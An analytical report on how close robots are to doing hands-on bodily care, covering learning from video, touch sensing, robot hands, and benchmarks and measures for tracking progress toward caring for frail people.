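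Figure tested the effect of the extra video by training models on one, two, four and eight units of it and keeping everything else the same. The error in predicting the robot's next movement fell with each doubling. The first three results could be used to predict the fourth to within 0.54% of the total change, 极客公园 reports. Generalist had claimed a similar pattern for its GEN-0 model in 2025. Language models also improved this regularly for years, which let companies decide how much to spend before they trained anything.

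The curve shows prediction error, though, and a person at home cares about success. Figure reports success rates for only two cases, with the video and without it, which is too few to show how fast failures will fall from here. If every doubling of the data halved the failure rate, cutting it from 44% to 1% would take about 44 times as much data. If every doubling cut it by a fifth, it would take 17 doublings, or about 130,000 times as much data. A rich company could collect the first amount but not the second. Better models could make either estimate obsolete.

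Variety in training data seems to matter more than volume. Fanqi Lin and colleagues ran more than 15,000 robot trials with policies trained on over 40,000 demonstrations. Performance rose roughly as a power law with the number of different places and objects, while more demonstrations in the same setting soon added little, according to The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI*. Similarly, Ai and colleagues found that removing the fifth of π0.7's robot data with the most varied tasks hurt its performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

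Video of people may also become more useful over time. Physical Intelligence found that its models benefited more from human video as their robot data became more varied. The network represented human hands and robot grippers as unrelated after little pretraining, but the two representations began to overlap as pretraining increased.

### What robots in people's homes do now

The robots families can order are well behind those in the tests. 1X offers its NEO humanoid for $499 a month. In July 2026, the company expected NEO to reach American homes by the end of the year, with operators still controlling it at first (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*).

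Each of NEO's newest hands has 25 degrees of freedom, counting the wrist, and sensors that detect pressure and the start of a slip. When a grape begins to slide, the hand can move to support it from below without squeezing harder. A similar response would be useful for holding a frail person's wrist. But according to a Wired report cited by 钟 (2026) in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, engineers had pre-programmed or remotely steered some of the movements in the demonstration video. NEO can carry about 25 kilograms for a sustained period, so it could not carry an adult. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, concludes that the hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

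Remote operation is easy to miss on film. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) examined ten videos from robot makers for a label stating that the robot was working by itself. Three videos, all from Figure, had such a label. Another had a partial label, five had none, and the researchers could not check the last. A video without a label can't count as evidence of autonomy, though the missing label doesn't prove that someone was steering the robot.

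The Stretch robot in New Hampshire shows what a much simpler machine can do for a disabled couple. An Associated Press report, carried by ABC News at the end of May 2026, describes Brian and Brenda Marquis, both 59. Brian has a brain injury from a 2012 car crash and now has dementia. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. They couldn't find enough home carers, so she wrote to a robotics professor at the University of New Hampshire to ask about robotic dogs.

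The professor's laboratory lent them a Stretch 4 instead, a slim wheeled robot that sits at a charging point between the kitchen and the bedroom. It plays the exercise videos and reminds Brian to eat, drink and take his medication.

This is useful because Brian can stand up and feed himself and only needs someone to remind him. The robot takes over some of the watching and prompting that Brenda would otherwise do. It falls outside the M1 to M5 scale because it never touches him. According to the report, a humanoid could be worse for such a household because it might trip and fall on someone who can't get out of the way.

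### From chores to bodies

Some of these models' skills would carry over to bodily care. On the morning described earlier, a robot would have to find its way to the bed, fold back the duvet, fetch a towel, open a drawer of clothes and pick out a shirt. Figure's and Physical Intelligence's robots now do versions of all these tasks. A model that can follow spoken instructions would also let the person direct the robot by saying "other arm" or "not yet".

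Retrying can be riskier when a robot is handling a person. It can usually retry a sleeve without harm, as it would a badly folded shirt, but a second attempt at catching someone who is sliding off a toilet seat may come too late.

#### Missing forces

π0.7 takes in images and joint positions but no force readings. Human video has the same gap, since film of a carer washing a sore heel shows where her hand goes and very little about how hard it presses. A model could train on millions of hours of such video and still have no example of a safe pressure.

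Optimists have a fair reply. An arm's controller typically pushes harder the further a joint lags behind its command, roughly

torque ≈ K × (commanded angle − actual angle)

where K is the stiffness of the controller. A policy with access to both angles can therefore estimate how much resistance the arm is meeting. The estimate is coarse, because friction in the joints hides small forces, and it can't show where on the skin the pressure falls. Newer robots also have more direct readings. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes fingertip touch sensors and palm cameras that feed straight into the policy. Whether a care robot needs much more touch than that is disputed, but companies are at least starting to collect the data.

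#### Too few demonstrations of care

Hao and colleagues gathered between three and six hours of dressing attempts, and Figure's app collects that much video in 6 to 12 seconds. Chores are easy to film, and most people don't mind a stranger seeing how they load a dishwasher. Few would upload a video of themselves washing their mother. She would also have to agree, and many people with dementia can't give informed consent.

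The shortage of demonstrations may be less severe than it looks, partly because a pretrained model needs fewer of them. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) reports that a video-based model fine-tuned on 20 operator demonstrations for each everyday task beat π0.5, especially on long tasks. Collecting 20 demonstrations of washing an arm would take an afternoon. But arms differ, and a model trained on one person's arm would probably do badly on another's.

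The finding about variety is encouraging here, because if extra demonstrations in one setting add little, a developer needs many bodies but only a few attempts on each. Running one session of 24 attempts, as in the dressing study, with each of a thousand volunteers would produce 24,000 attempts. That might cost a few million dollars, compared with the $3.5 billion Figure has committed to computing. Nobody has done it, probably because chores and factory work look like larger markets.

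The privacy problem also has partial solutions. Medical schools already pay trained volunteers to let students practise intimate examinations on them, and a robotics company could do the same. Carers could wear pressure-sensing gloves at work, which would record forces without filming anyone's face. But the paid volunteers would mostly be healthy and cooperative, so examples of people who are in pain, have contracted limbs or resist care would still be the hardest to get.

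A laboratory could test the inference from chores to care directly and fairly cheaply. It would train two policies on the same washing or dressing demonstrations, one starting from a foundation model and the other from scratch, and then try both on people who were not in the demonstrations. In Figure's version of this experiment, on chores, the two policies scored 56% and 9% respectively. A gap close to that size on human arms would be a good reason to bring the M4 date forward by several years. If the two policies scored about the same, the progress in unfamiliar bedrooms would be much weaker evidence about care.

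## Moravec's paradox, touch and robot hands

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess and algebra, have been easier to automate than tasks a toddler does without thinking, such as picking up a cup. Roboticists and investors often cite it as a reason to expect skilled robot hands to arrive late. If they are right, bodily care should arrive very late, because nearly all of it is perception and movement.

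Moravec's paradox is a poor guide to when robots will manage bodily care. Forecasters can learn more from the narrower argument that care depends on touch, which robots sense badly and almost nobody has recorded.

### Moravec's argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the paradox in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He thought it comparatively easy to get a computer to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

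Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement have about a billion years of evolution behind them, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at sensing and moving that both seem easy, and reasoning seems hard because the brain is still bad at it.

In *The Universal Robot*, an essay from the early 1990s, Moravec judged computers to be a million times better than people at arithmetic and a million times worse at perception and movement. He explained the gap in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* by noting that a computer does a sum with as few switching operations as possible, while a person uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second.

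In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls estimating the brain's computing power. He began with the retina, which biologists understood well enough to compare with computer vision programs. Matching its detection of edges and motion would take about a billion operations a second. Scaling up by the number of neurons gave 10 trillion operations a second for the whole brain, ten million times what robotics laboratories' computers could do in the mid-1980s. From the falling price of computing, he expected a $10,000 machine to reach that level by about 2020 or 2030. He later scaled by brain volume instead, which raised the estimate to 100 trillion, but the price of computing had been falling faster than before, so he still expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2030.

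### Three readings of the paradox

People who cite Moravec's paradox may mean that machines acquired abstract skills first, that movement takes more computing, or that data on movement are missing. These claims lead to different expectations about robot care.

#### Abstract skills came first

The paradox has held up fairly well as a remark about history. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Robots have achieved nothing comparable. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that the public can't try any robot equivalent of ChatGPT, and that most progress is visible only in test facilities and demonstration videos. Sunday's and Figure's trials in homes are small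 exceptions.

Driverless taxis are a partial exception to the paradox, since driving depends on perception and movement, yet Waymo runs a commercial service. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* reports that Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. But cars are meant to avoid touching things. Robots seem to be acquiring physical skills roughly in order of how much contact they involve, with driving first, then handling towels and toys, and handling people last. This order suggests that robots will remind people to wash long before they wash them, as the New Hampshire robot's work already illustrates, but it doesn't show how long that will take.

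#### Movement takes more computing

Robots must need something besides computing power to become dexterous. Moravec's hardware forecast was about right, since a top consumer graphics card costing a few thousand dollars now does around 100 trillion simple operations a second. Erdil (2024) estimates in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that the brain does between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion, similar to one H100, a chip used in AI data centres. Laboratories have had such chips for years without giving robots human-like dexterity.

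Erdil thinks children can learn to use their hands from far less data than robots need because of the brain's learning algorithms. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take roughly 100 terabytes to describe at one byte each. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so genes can't specify the connections one by one. Evolution must instead have improved the brain's overall design and the way it learns. It had the most time to do this for skills that are both old and important for survival, such as movement.

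In December 2024, Erdil expected AI to automate the reasoning in mathematics and research before the work of plumbers and surgeons. His prediction about mathematics has held up. His argument implies that robots won't manage bodily care until learning algorithms improve or developers have enough data to make up for poor algorithms.

#### The data are missing

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes the paradox to sparse data. People write down their reasoning, but nobody posts detailed instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, and few could put the movement into words. If that is right, robots could learn care fairly quickly once somebody collected the right data, but care would lag behind chores because so few people record care.

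The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates in *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that the text and images used to train a large vision-language model amount to about 100,000 years of material when converted into time. At the 50,000 hours a day that Figure was collecting in September 2026, reaching that total would take about 48 years. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a language model, and Figure's rate has been rising.

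Physical Intelligence's own test suggests that each new task needs much less data. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks at Robust.AI, had published 15 household challenges for robots, including using a key and turning a sock inside out. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its model on less than nine hours of data for most of the tasks it tried, and the model succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. A vision-language model that received the same fine-tuning but no robot pretraining never succeeded.

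Missing data explains the record better than the other two readings. It accounts for why robots have improved so much faster at folding than at dressing, although both involve cloth and similar arms. It also gives forecasters a measure to track, the number of hours of bodily care that anyone has recorded.

### The case against using the paradox

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it reflects which problems AI researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, and others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers rarely discuss either kind. They mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes human and machine difficulty look like opposites.

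Narayanan also warns that the paradox gives false comfort about robotics. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill easy for people and hard for machines until its performance jumped in 2012 and 2013. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but lacked suitable chips. A similar jump could happen in robotics, so the paradox alone can't justify a late date for M4.

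The selection argument weakens forecasts about care less than it weakens broader forecasts. Even if a task's difficulty for humans is unrelated to its difficulty for machines across all possible tasks, washing a frail person is still easy for a carer and hard for a robot, so a forecaster has to ask why.

Narayanan thinks AI improves quickly when it can make millions of attempts and get immediate, accurate feedback, as in chess. In January 2026 he described AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in scientific research as "very much unsolved". That now looks too pessimistic for mathematics, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in a form that a computer could check step by step, so it fits his explanation. No comparable check exists for a bed bath. A camera can check some of the washing, but a sore may not appear until the next day.

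### Brooks's argument about touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, Brooks argues that companies are training their robots on the wrong data. He has built humanoids since 1992, and his former company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of robots with humanoid upper bodies. He now works on wheeled warehouse robots, so he also has a commercial interest in the argument.

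Brooks argues that the successes optimists cite for learning from huge datasets, in speech, images and text, each depended on engineers already having a good way to represent the data. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Image networks rely on a grid that keeps neighbouring points together. Writing had already turned speech into symbols. Nobody has developed a standard way to record, store and play back touch, so a network trained on video of hands never gets the touch information that guided them.

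A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. They differ in whether they respond to steady or changing pressure, and in whether they cover a tiny spot or a wide area. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were anaesthetised, she took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles.

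Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing, because their policies react from moment to moment, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. For example, a carer who feels a thumb catch in a cuff backs the sleeve off before trying again. π0.7's step-by-step prompts partly address this objection, but the model doesn't use touch to detect when the plan has gone wrong.

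In January 2026 Brooks applied the argument to care, writing that no existing robot can sense and control force well enough to help someone safely into bed or onto a toilet. He wrote that the remaining problems are in design and materials, so machine learning won't fix them. He expects robots in real use to remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

### How far cameras can replace touch

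The best reply to Brooks came from Holson's challenges, which Brooks had cited as examples of what robots couldn't do. Holson expected the hardest to take a year or more, but Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of the 15 within months, with cameras alone. Brooks had singled out two of these tasks, hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* still lists the shirt task as unclaimed, but not the peanut butter task.

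Holson told Scientific American that a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, can stand in for touch because it captures the rubber fingertips bending and the object deforming. A robot spreading peanut butter estimates force from how the knife bends and the bread squashes. Holson admits that he "wildly underestimated" this approach. He also warns that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock.

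This method should help with some care, such as wiping the top of a forearm. It fails when the contact is out of sight, such as under a person's back, inside a sleeve or between skin folds. A reader of Brooks's essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could pick the right object out of a bag they can't see into. Tucking a sling under someone poses a similar problem, because the hands are out of sight.

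Small errors in position also matter more on a body. Holson, in a list of limitations that Brooks quotes, guessed that robots trained by demonstration were precise to between 1 and 3 centimetres, which is good enough for towels. A robot arm's controller pushes harder the further the arm is from its target, so an error of 1 to 3 centimetres into the skin adds 5 to 15 newtons at a moderate stiffness of 500 newtons per metre. The top of that range is close to the 18 newtons at which Hao and colleagues ended a dressing attempt. Reducing the stiffness to 100 newtons per metre cuts the extra force to between 1 and 3 newtons. But if the robot then holds up a person's 3-kilogram arm, its hand sags by about 30 centimetres unless it corrects for the weight. To know the weight, it has to sense force somewhere.

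### The state of hands and sensors

Most working robots still have a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. According to Brooks, jointed fingers have never been strong and durable enough for industrial use. Suction cups have improved much more, but they are designed for parcels and could bruise fragile skin.

Two-finger grippers already limit what robots can do with clothes. Physical Intelligence couldn't attempt the dress-shirt task because its robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Carers usually start dressing a person's weak arm by putting a hand up the sleeve, which the same gripper would be too wide to do.

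Hands with many joints, such as NEO's slip-sensing hand, are improving. *Severed robot hand looks like a futuristic Thing from ‘The Addams Family’* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a detached hand that can type on a keyboard and play a video game. Typing shows that the fingers can move independently and accurately, but a key needs only a light tap and doesn't pull away.

Fingertip sensors are better than Brooks's essay suggests. In 2024 Meta announced Digit 360, an artificial fingertip that has more than eight million sensing points and can detect forces of about a thousandth of a newton. Figure announced in *Introducing Figure 03* (2025) that its humanoid's fingertips could detect a weight of three grams. Either sensor should be sensitive enough to feel a thumb catching in a cuff.

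For touch sensors, coverage is a bigger problem than sensitivity. Carers steady people with their palms, forearms and chests, so a robot would need to sense contact in all those places. Its sensors would also have to survive soap, water and daily disinfection, and few robots come close to meeting these requirements.

Even a perfect sensor wouldn't supply the missing recordings. The clinicians' gloves in the bathing study by Lakshmipathy and colleagues had about one pressure pad for every 260 of the receptors Brooks counts. Brooks points to another approach, from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which the operator wears a device that holds a robot hand about 10 centimetres from their own. The operator moves both hands together and feels the forces on the robot's joints while its touch sensors record the contact. This produces data in the form the robot will later receive. Collection is slow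 because each hour of data takes an hour of someone's time, but the approach could work for care if enough carers took part.

This makes Brooks's point about recordings stronger than his point about sensors. The lack of recordings is also easier for a company to fix with money. A public dataset with thousands of hours of touch readings from real care would be a good reason to bring the M4 date forward, probably a better one than another record for folding.

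### Weight, falls and wheels

Brooks also objects that a two-legged robot has to be either too light to help or too heavy to be safe. Many manufacturers have chosen to build light humanoids, and Brooks pointed out in January 2026 that such robots can't physically support an elderly person.

A heavier robot is much more dangerous when it loses its balance. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions multiplies its weight by eight, and Brooks estimates that it needs eight times the energy to stay upright. If it topples, it releases about 16 times the energy, because it is eight times heavier and falls from twice the height. Its legs may also thrash as the motors add energy to recover its balance. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot, which isn't possible in many bathrooms.

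An emergency stop doesn't solve this, because cutting the power to a balancing robot may make it fall. Rethink partly solved the problem for its robots' arms by having the motors act as brakes when the power went off, so an arm above someone came down slowly. Brooks thinks similar solutions for falling humanoids may be possible, but somebody still has to invent them.

Putting the robot on wheels avoids most of the problem. Holson favours what he calls a centaur, with arms and a head on a wheeled base, because it doesn't have to balance. The base can also be heavy enough to stop the robot tipping when it lifts someone. AIREC already has this form, and Brooks expects future "humanoids" to have wheels for feet. His argument about weight is therefore strong only against two-legged care robots.

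Wheels have their own drawbacks in an unstructured home. A heavy base can crush a foot, and it may not fit between the bed and the wall. Brooks notes that Amazon's Astro robot and Matic's vacuum cleaner navigate homes impressively but can't manage a single step. Under the M4 criterion, installers could bring a ramp for a shower step but could not rebuild the stairs.

Brooks would like someone to build a more specialised machine than a humanoid, with a body, arms and hands designed only for moving frail people. It would work alongside one human carer. He thinks the pair could provide much more care than the carer alone, which is plausible where lifting someone now takes two people. The machine would not meet the M4 criterion, because the carer would still be there. But if it recorded the forces in every lift, it would produce the kind of data nobody has yet.

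## Choosing benchmarks

Figure's trial in 30 homes, the sleeve studies and the washing studies each used their own tasks and definitions of success, so their results can't be combined to show a trend. A benchmark, a fixed test that many teams take under the same rules, would allow that. Existing robot benchmarks mostly measure chores, and the few resources built for care have no record of yearly scores. A forecaster can still use both, but has to know which part of the problem each one covers.

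### What a benchmark would need

The ideal benchmark for M4 would involve contact with real people, or with a substitute whose scores track results on people. *RoboWorld* (2026) shows how to check a substitute. Its neural network imitates a robot's surroundings so that a policy can practise inside it, and an AI model judges the attempts. Across eight policies on tabletop tasks, the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with scores from real robots, and 0.944 with a different AI judge. Nobody seems to have published a similar check for a simulated patient or a mannequin, and until someone does, a high score on either is weak evidence of how a robot would perform on people.

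The benchmark should also use bodies and homes that the robot did not train on and test whole routines, because robots often fail between steps. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye et al., 2026) cites a study in which a robot completed one skill but left things in a state from which the next skill couldn't start. Similarly, a sleeve that is on but twisted makes the cuff harder to fasten.

The organisers would have to count every human intervention, including resets between attempts, and report harm such as falls, bruises and excessive pressure. Some of the tasks also have to stay the same from year to year. Contest organisers tend to make their tests harder, which helps research but makes it difficult to track progress over time.

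### Epoch AI's five grades

The most useful general yardstick is the scale that Rivière and Denain published for Epoch AI in February 2026. It has five grades:

- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task, and core abilities are unproven even in controlled settings.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability in controlled settings.
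- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world within a limited area or role.
- Production deployment: robots do it commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

For each task, Rivière and Denain wrote a short definition and looked for the best robot of any shape, ignoring robots that follow a script or rely on an operator. They then judged that robot's reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and ability to cope with new places and objects.

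They graded 14 tasks, none of them bodily care. Two were at the early research stage, five had significant limits, three were validated in the lab, two were in pilot deployment and two were in production. No household task got past "validated in lab". The task closest to care was carrying a person around a large building. They put it at pilot deployment because autonomous wheelchairs already take passengers between floors at Narita Airport, though these wheelchairs don't have to get anyone into the seat.

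Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but did not consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day and a family that is out doesn't care if the laundry takes all afternoon. This reasoning mostly doesn't apply to care, because the person has to be there. If a carer takes 45 minutes to wash and dress someone, a robot five times slower would take nearly four hours, with the person wet or half undressed for much of it.

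Their finding on generalisation carries over much better. They regard generalisation as the main bottleneck, since most demonstrations show a robot adapted to one task in one setting. They also point out that moving around is easier than handling things because a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass.

The grades are judgements, and they go out of date quickly. Sunday's folding trial in 20 homes would probably move laundry up to pilot deployment, less than a year after Epoch graded it. The scale is useful partly because a forecaster can regrade the same tasks every year to track such changes.

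### Simulated households

BEHAVIOR is a contest in which teams control a simulated robot doing chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The robot has a wheeled base, two arms and simple grippers. Each of the 100 tasks comes with 200 demonstrations by human operators, about 1,950 hours across all tasks (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*). The robot is allowed 1.5 times the operators' average time to finish a task.

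The organisers of the BEHAVIOR Challenge rank teams by Q-score, which the *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the fraction of a task's sub-goals that the robot completes. They also report how often the robot completes the whole task, which matters more for care.

The 2025 winner finished 12.4% of attempts, with a Q-score of 0.260, and the 2026 winner finished 48.2%, with a Q-score of 0.683. These results aren't directly comparable, because the 2026 contest had twice as many tasks and a tighter time limit. He and colleagues, who came second in 2026 with 41.2%, provide a fairer comparison. On the 50 tasks from 2025, their system finished 38.1% of the public test cases, more than three times the 2025 winner's 11.2%, despite having less time.

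That progress is fast, and some widely quoted numbers are already out of date. The 88% failure rate on household tasks that Ticong reported in April 2026 closely matches the 2025 winner's result and may well come from it. The 2026 winner's failure rate was 52%.

Not all of the gain would carry over to a real home, though. He and colleagues began with one policy for all 100 tasks, which finished 21.3%. They roughly doubled this by adding 17 sets of adjustments for groups of tasks, further adjustments for picking, placing, opening and closing, and hand-set rules for the gripper. A family's home wouldn't have 200 demonstrations of each chore to train on. The improvement by Larchenko and colleagues is more likely to be general. They kept the design that won in 2025 and mainly trained it for longer, and their Q-score on the same 50 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371.

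Forecasters should discount the scores that teams report for themselves. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 45.4% full success on the public test cases for a system that combines several AI agents. The contest entry listed under the same method scored 32.0% on the organisers' private test. That entry may have been an earlier version, but a forecaster should use the private score.

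General-purpose AI agents have also become competitive. Larchenko and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 14 tasks where their own policy was weak, letting it control the robot through software tools. It averaged a Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy. Another team used the same model on all 100 tasks and completed 37%, but preparation and execution took more than 400 minutes per task in total. An agent that slow could plan a morning's care the night before, but it couldn't react if the person started to slip.

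BEHAVIOR measures how well a robot can complete tasks with dozens of steps, which M4 requires, but none of its tasks involve caring for a person. The policy receives camera images, depth and the robot's joint readings, but no touch data. The tasks and demonstrations all take place in the same seven simulated houses. A winning policy that scored 90% would have solved long chores in familiar rooms. That would be a good reason to expect better household robots, but only a modest reason to expect M4 sooner.

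### Contests with real robots

Real-robot tests avoid the errors of simulation, but they are expensive because they require a robot and someone to reset the scene after each attempt. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) shares this work among laboratories. It compared seven policies in more than 600 paired trials at seven institutions. Evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings, run two policies without knowing which is which, and report which did better.

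RoboArena gives more variety than any fixed list of tasks, but it produces a ranking, which can't show how close the best robot is to being good enough. The order would stay the same if every policy improved by the same amount. Rankings also attract cheating. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered to evaluate policies for RoboArena often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

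Other contests let teams submit a policy over the internet to run on the organisers' robots. *RoboChallenge* (2025) uses 30 tabletop tasks and records both full success and partial progress, which suits a trend line better. *RoboDojo* (2026) pairs a standard real-robot set-up with simulated tests. According to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, GPT-6 Astra ranked above all 40 public policies in a comparison on 42 RoboDojo tasks. It was still weak at precise and fast movements, and those weaknesses matter a great deal when a robot is handling a person's arm.

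Holson's household challenges, which Physical Intelligence calls the Robot Olympics, are the easiest to understand but the least useful for tracking progress. Physical Intelligence averaged 52% on tasks it had collected data for, in its own settings. Rivière and Denain noticed that its robot turned a key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned that particular lock. Robots have also already done 11 of the 15 challenges, which leaves little progress to measure.

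### Care simulators and datasets

Researchers have built a few resources for care itself. Assistive Gym, released by Zackory Erickson and colleagues in 2020, simulates a robot that scratches a person's itch, washes them in bed, feeds them, gives them a drink, dresses them or moves their arm. Its scoring penalises the robot for pressing too hard, which is at least a crude measure of harm. RCareWorld, from 2022, adds simulated homes and people with different limits on their movement.

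Both cover the right tasks, but neither has become a standard benchmark with scores that forecasters can follow from year to year. They also share the weaknesses of simulated cloth and skin described earlier. An inexpensive and very informative study would run eight dressing policies in one of these simulators and then on a dozen volunteers to check whether the simulator ranks the policies correctly, as *RoboWorld* did for tabletop tasks.

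OpenRoboCare, a 2025 dataset, contains video, eye movements and touch readings from 21 occupational therapists doing 15 care tasks on two mannequins. It should help to train robots, and a laboratory could score a policy by how closely it matches the therapists. But mannequins don't flinch or refuse, so a close match would be little evidence of how the policy would handle people who do.

### Measuring robots by length of task

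Software agents have a popular yardstick that robots lack. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's 50% time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, the simplest version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β log₂(h / t)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

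METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon measure beyond software. Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every 2 to 6 months, while the horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system took about 20 months to double. METR also collected data on RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, but published no trend for it, and there seems to be no established time-horizon series for robots.

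BEHAVIOR's results allow a rough estimate of robots' time horizon. METR assumes β is about 0.6 when only an overall score is available. Humans took an average of 397 seconds per task in 2025 and 352 seconds in 2026. If every task took the average time, the winners' scores would imply a horizon of about 40 seconds in 2025 and a little over 5 minutes in 2026. That is three doublings in a year, close to the pace METR found for software. On the 50 tasks common to both years, the runner-up's scores give a slightly slower rate. The β comes from software, and the robots had trained on these exact chores, so the horizon lengths are much less informative than the trend.

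Applying the same measure to bodily care would be a mistake, because it only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines, and that isn't true of care. A carer can roll a frail person onto one side in less than a minute, while folding a basket of laundry might take half an hour. Yet robots now fold laundry in strangers' homes, and nobody has shown one rolling a frail person without help. METR drops the measure where human time predicts success too weakly, as it did for questions about videos.

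Even for software, the time a task takes people is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They want a similar scale for robotics but warn that human time may not be the best basis. For care, a better basis might be how much of the person's weight the robot bears, or how little the person can help. Researchers could test either by checking whether it predicts which tasks robots fail.

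Time horizons also fit care poorly, because much of a carer's skill consists of knowing the person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon is closer to what a newcomer could do in that time than to what an experienced employee could.

METR's treatment of Tesla is a better model for care. METR took the average distance between driver takeovers and converted it into time. At three hours of care a day, the M4 limit allows one call-out per 90 hours of care. In the dressing trials by Sun and colleagues, about 11% of sleeve attempts failed. If an attempt takes a minute and a half, the robot fails roughly once every 14 minutes. Reaching 90 hours would require an improvement of about 400 times, or between eight and nine doublings, which would take about 14 years at Tesla's rate and about three at the rate implied by BEHAVIOR.

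Neither number is a forecast of M4. A robot can often retry putting on a sleeve without calling anyone, which shortens the gap, while frail people and harder tasks lengthen it. But the calculation shows that the rate of improvement matters more than today's exact score, and nobody has measured that rate for care.

### Grading the five care tasks

The grades below apply Epoch's scale to care, using the evidence already described. Each grade is for a robot doing the whole task without human help, caring for a willing adult who can follow instructions.

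| Task | Grade | Main reason | What would raise it by one grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeding | Validated in lab | Short, successful trials in a few users' homes | Months of ordinary use, with call-outs counted |
| Dressing | Significant limits in lab | Sleeves, coats and socks on volunteers, but no full outfit | A full outfit put on and taken off people new to the robot |
| Washing | Significant limits in lab | Forearms and lower legs, but not the groin or skin folds | A whole-body wash and dry on volunteers |
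| Lifting | Early research stage | Working alone, a robot has lifted only a light mannequin | An unaided lift at adult weight, or a sling fitted to a volunteer |
| Toileting | Early research stage | Rolling a person onto one side | A full pad change on a mannequin |

Feeding is the hardest task to grade. Companies sell feeding arms, but the best-known one scoops along a fixed path, and Epoch excludes scripted robots. The more adaptive systems have had only brief home trials. Grading feeding "validated in lab" is consistent with Epoch's treatment of bedroom tidying, which it kept at that grade although robots had done it in unfamiliar homes.

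The grades would be lower for the people M4 requires. Feeding would probably drop by a grade for people with dementia, and dressing would drop to the early research stage for people who can't stand, because robots have barely tried putting trousers on them.

Epoch's scale gives dressing and washing the same grade as cleaning a kitchen and taking out the rubbish, which seems wrong as a guide to dates. A mediocre kitchen robot can go on sale and improve in use, but a robot can't be left alone with anybody if it is mediocre at washing people. The scale includes safety only at the top grade, so a forecaster should expect care tasks to spend longer than chores between "validated in lab" and "pilot deployment".

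### The measures to follow

The best single measure would be hours of hands-on care per human intervention, for people and homes absent from the training data, with injuries reported alongside. No developer publishes it. Even a poor figure, such as one intervention an hour, would give forecasters a starting point, and a second figure a year later would let them estimate the rate of change.

Until then, the most useful care-specific number may come from the sleeve trials, where Hao and colleagues' robot covered only 40% of the upper arm when volunteers lowered their arms. Any laboratory with a robot arm and a few volunteers could repeat that test each year, and it involves two of the main difficulties, a hidden limb and a person who isn't helping.

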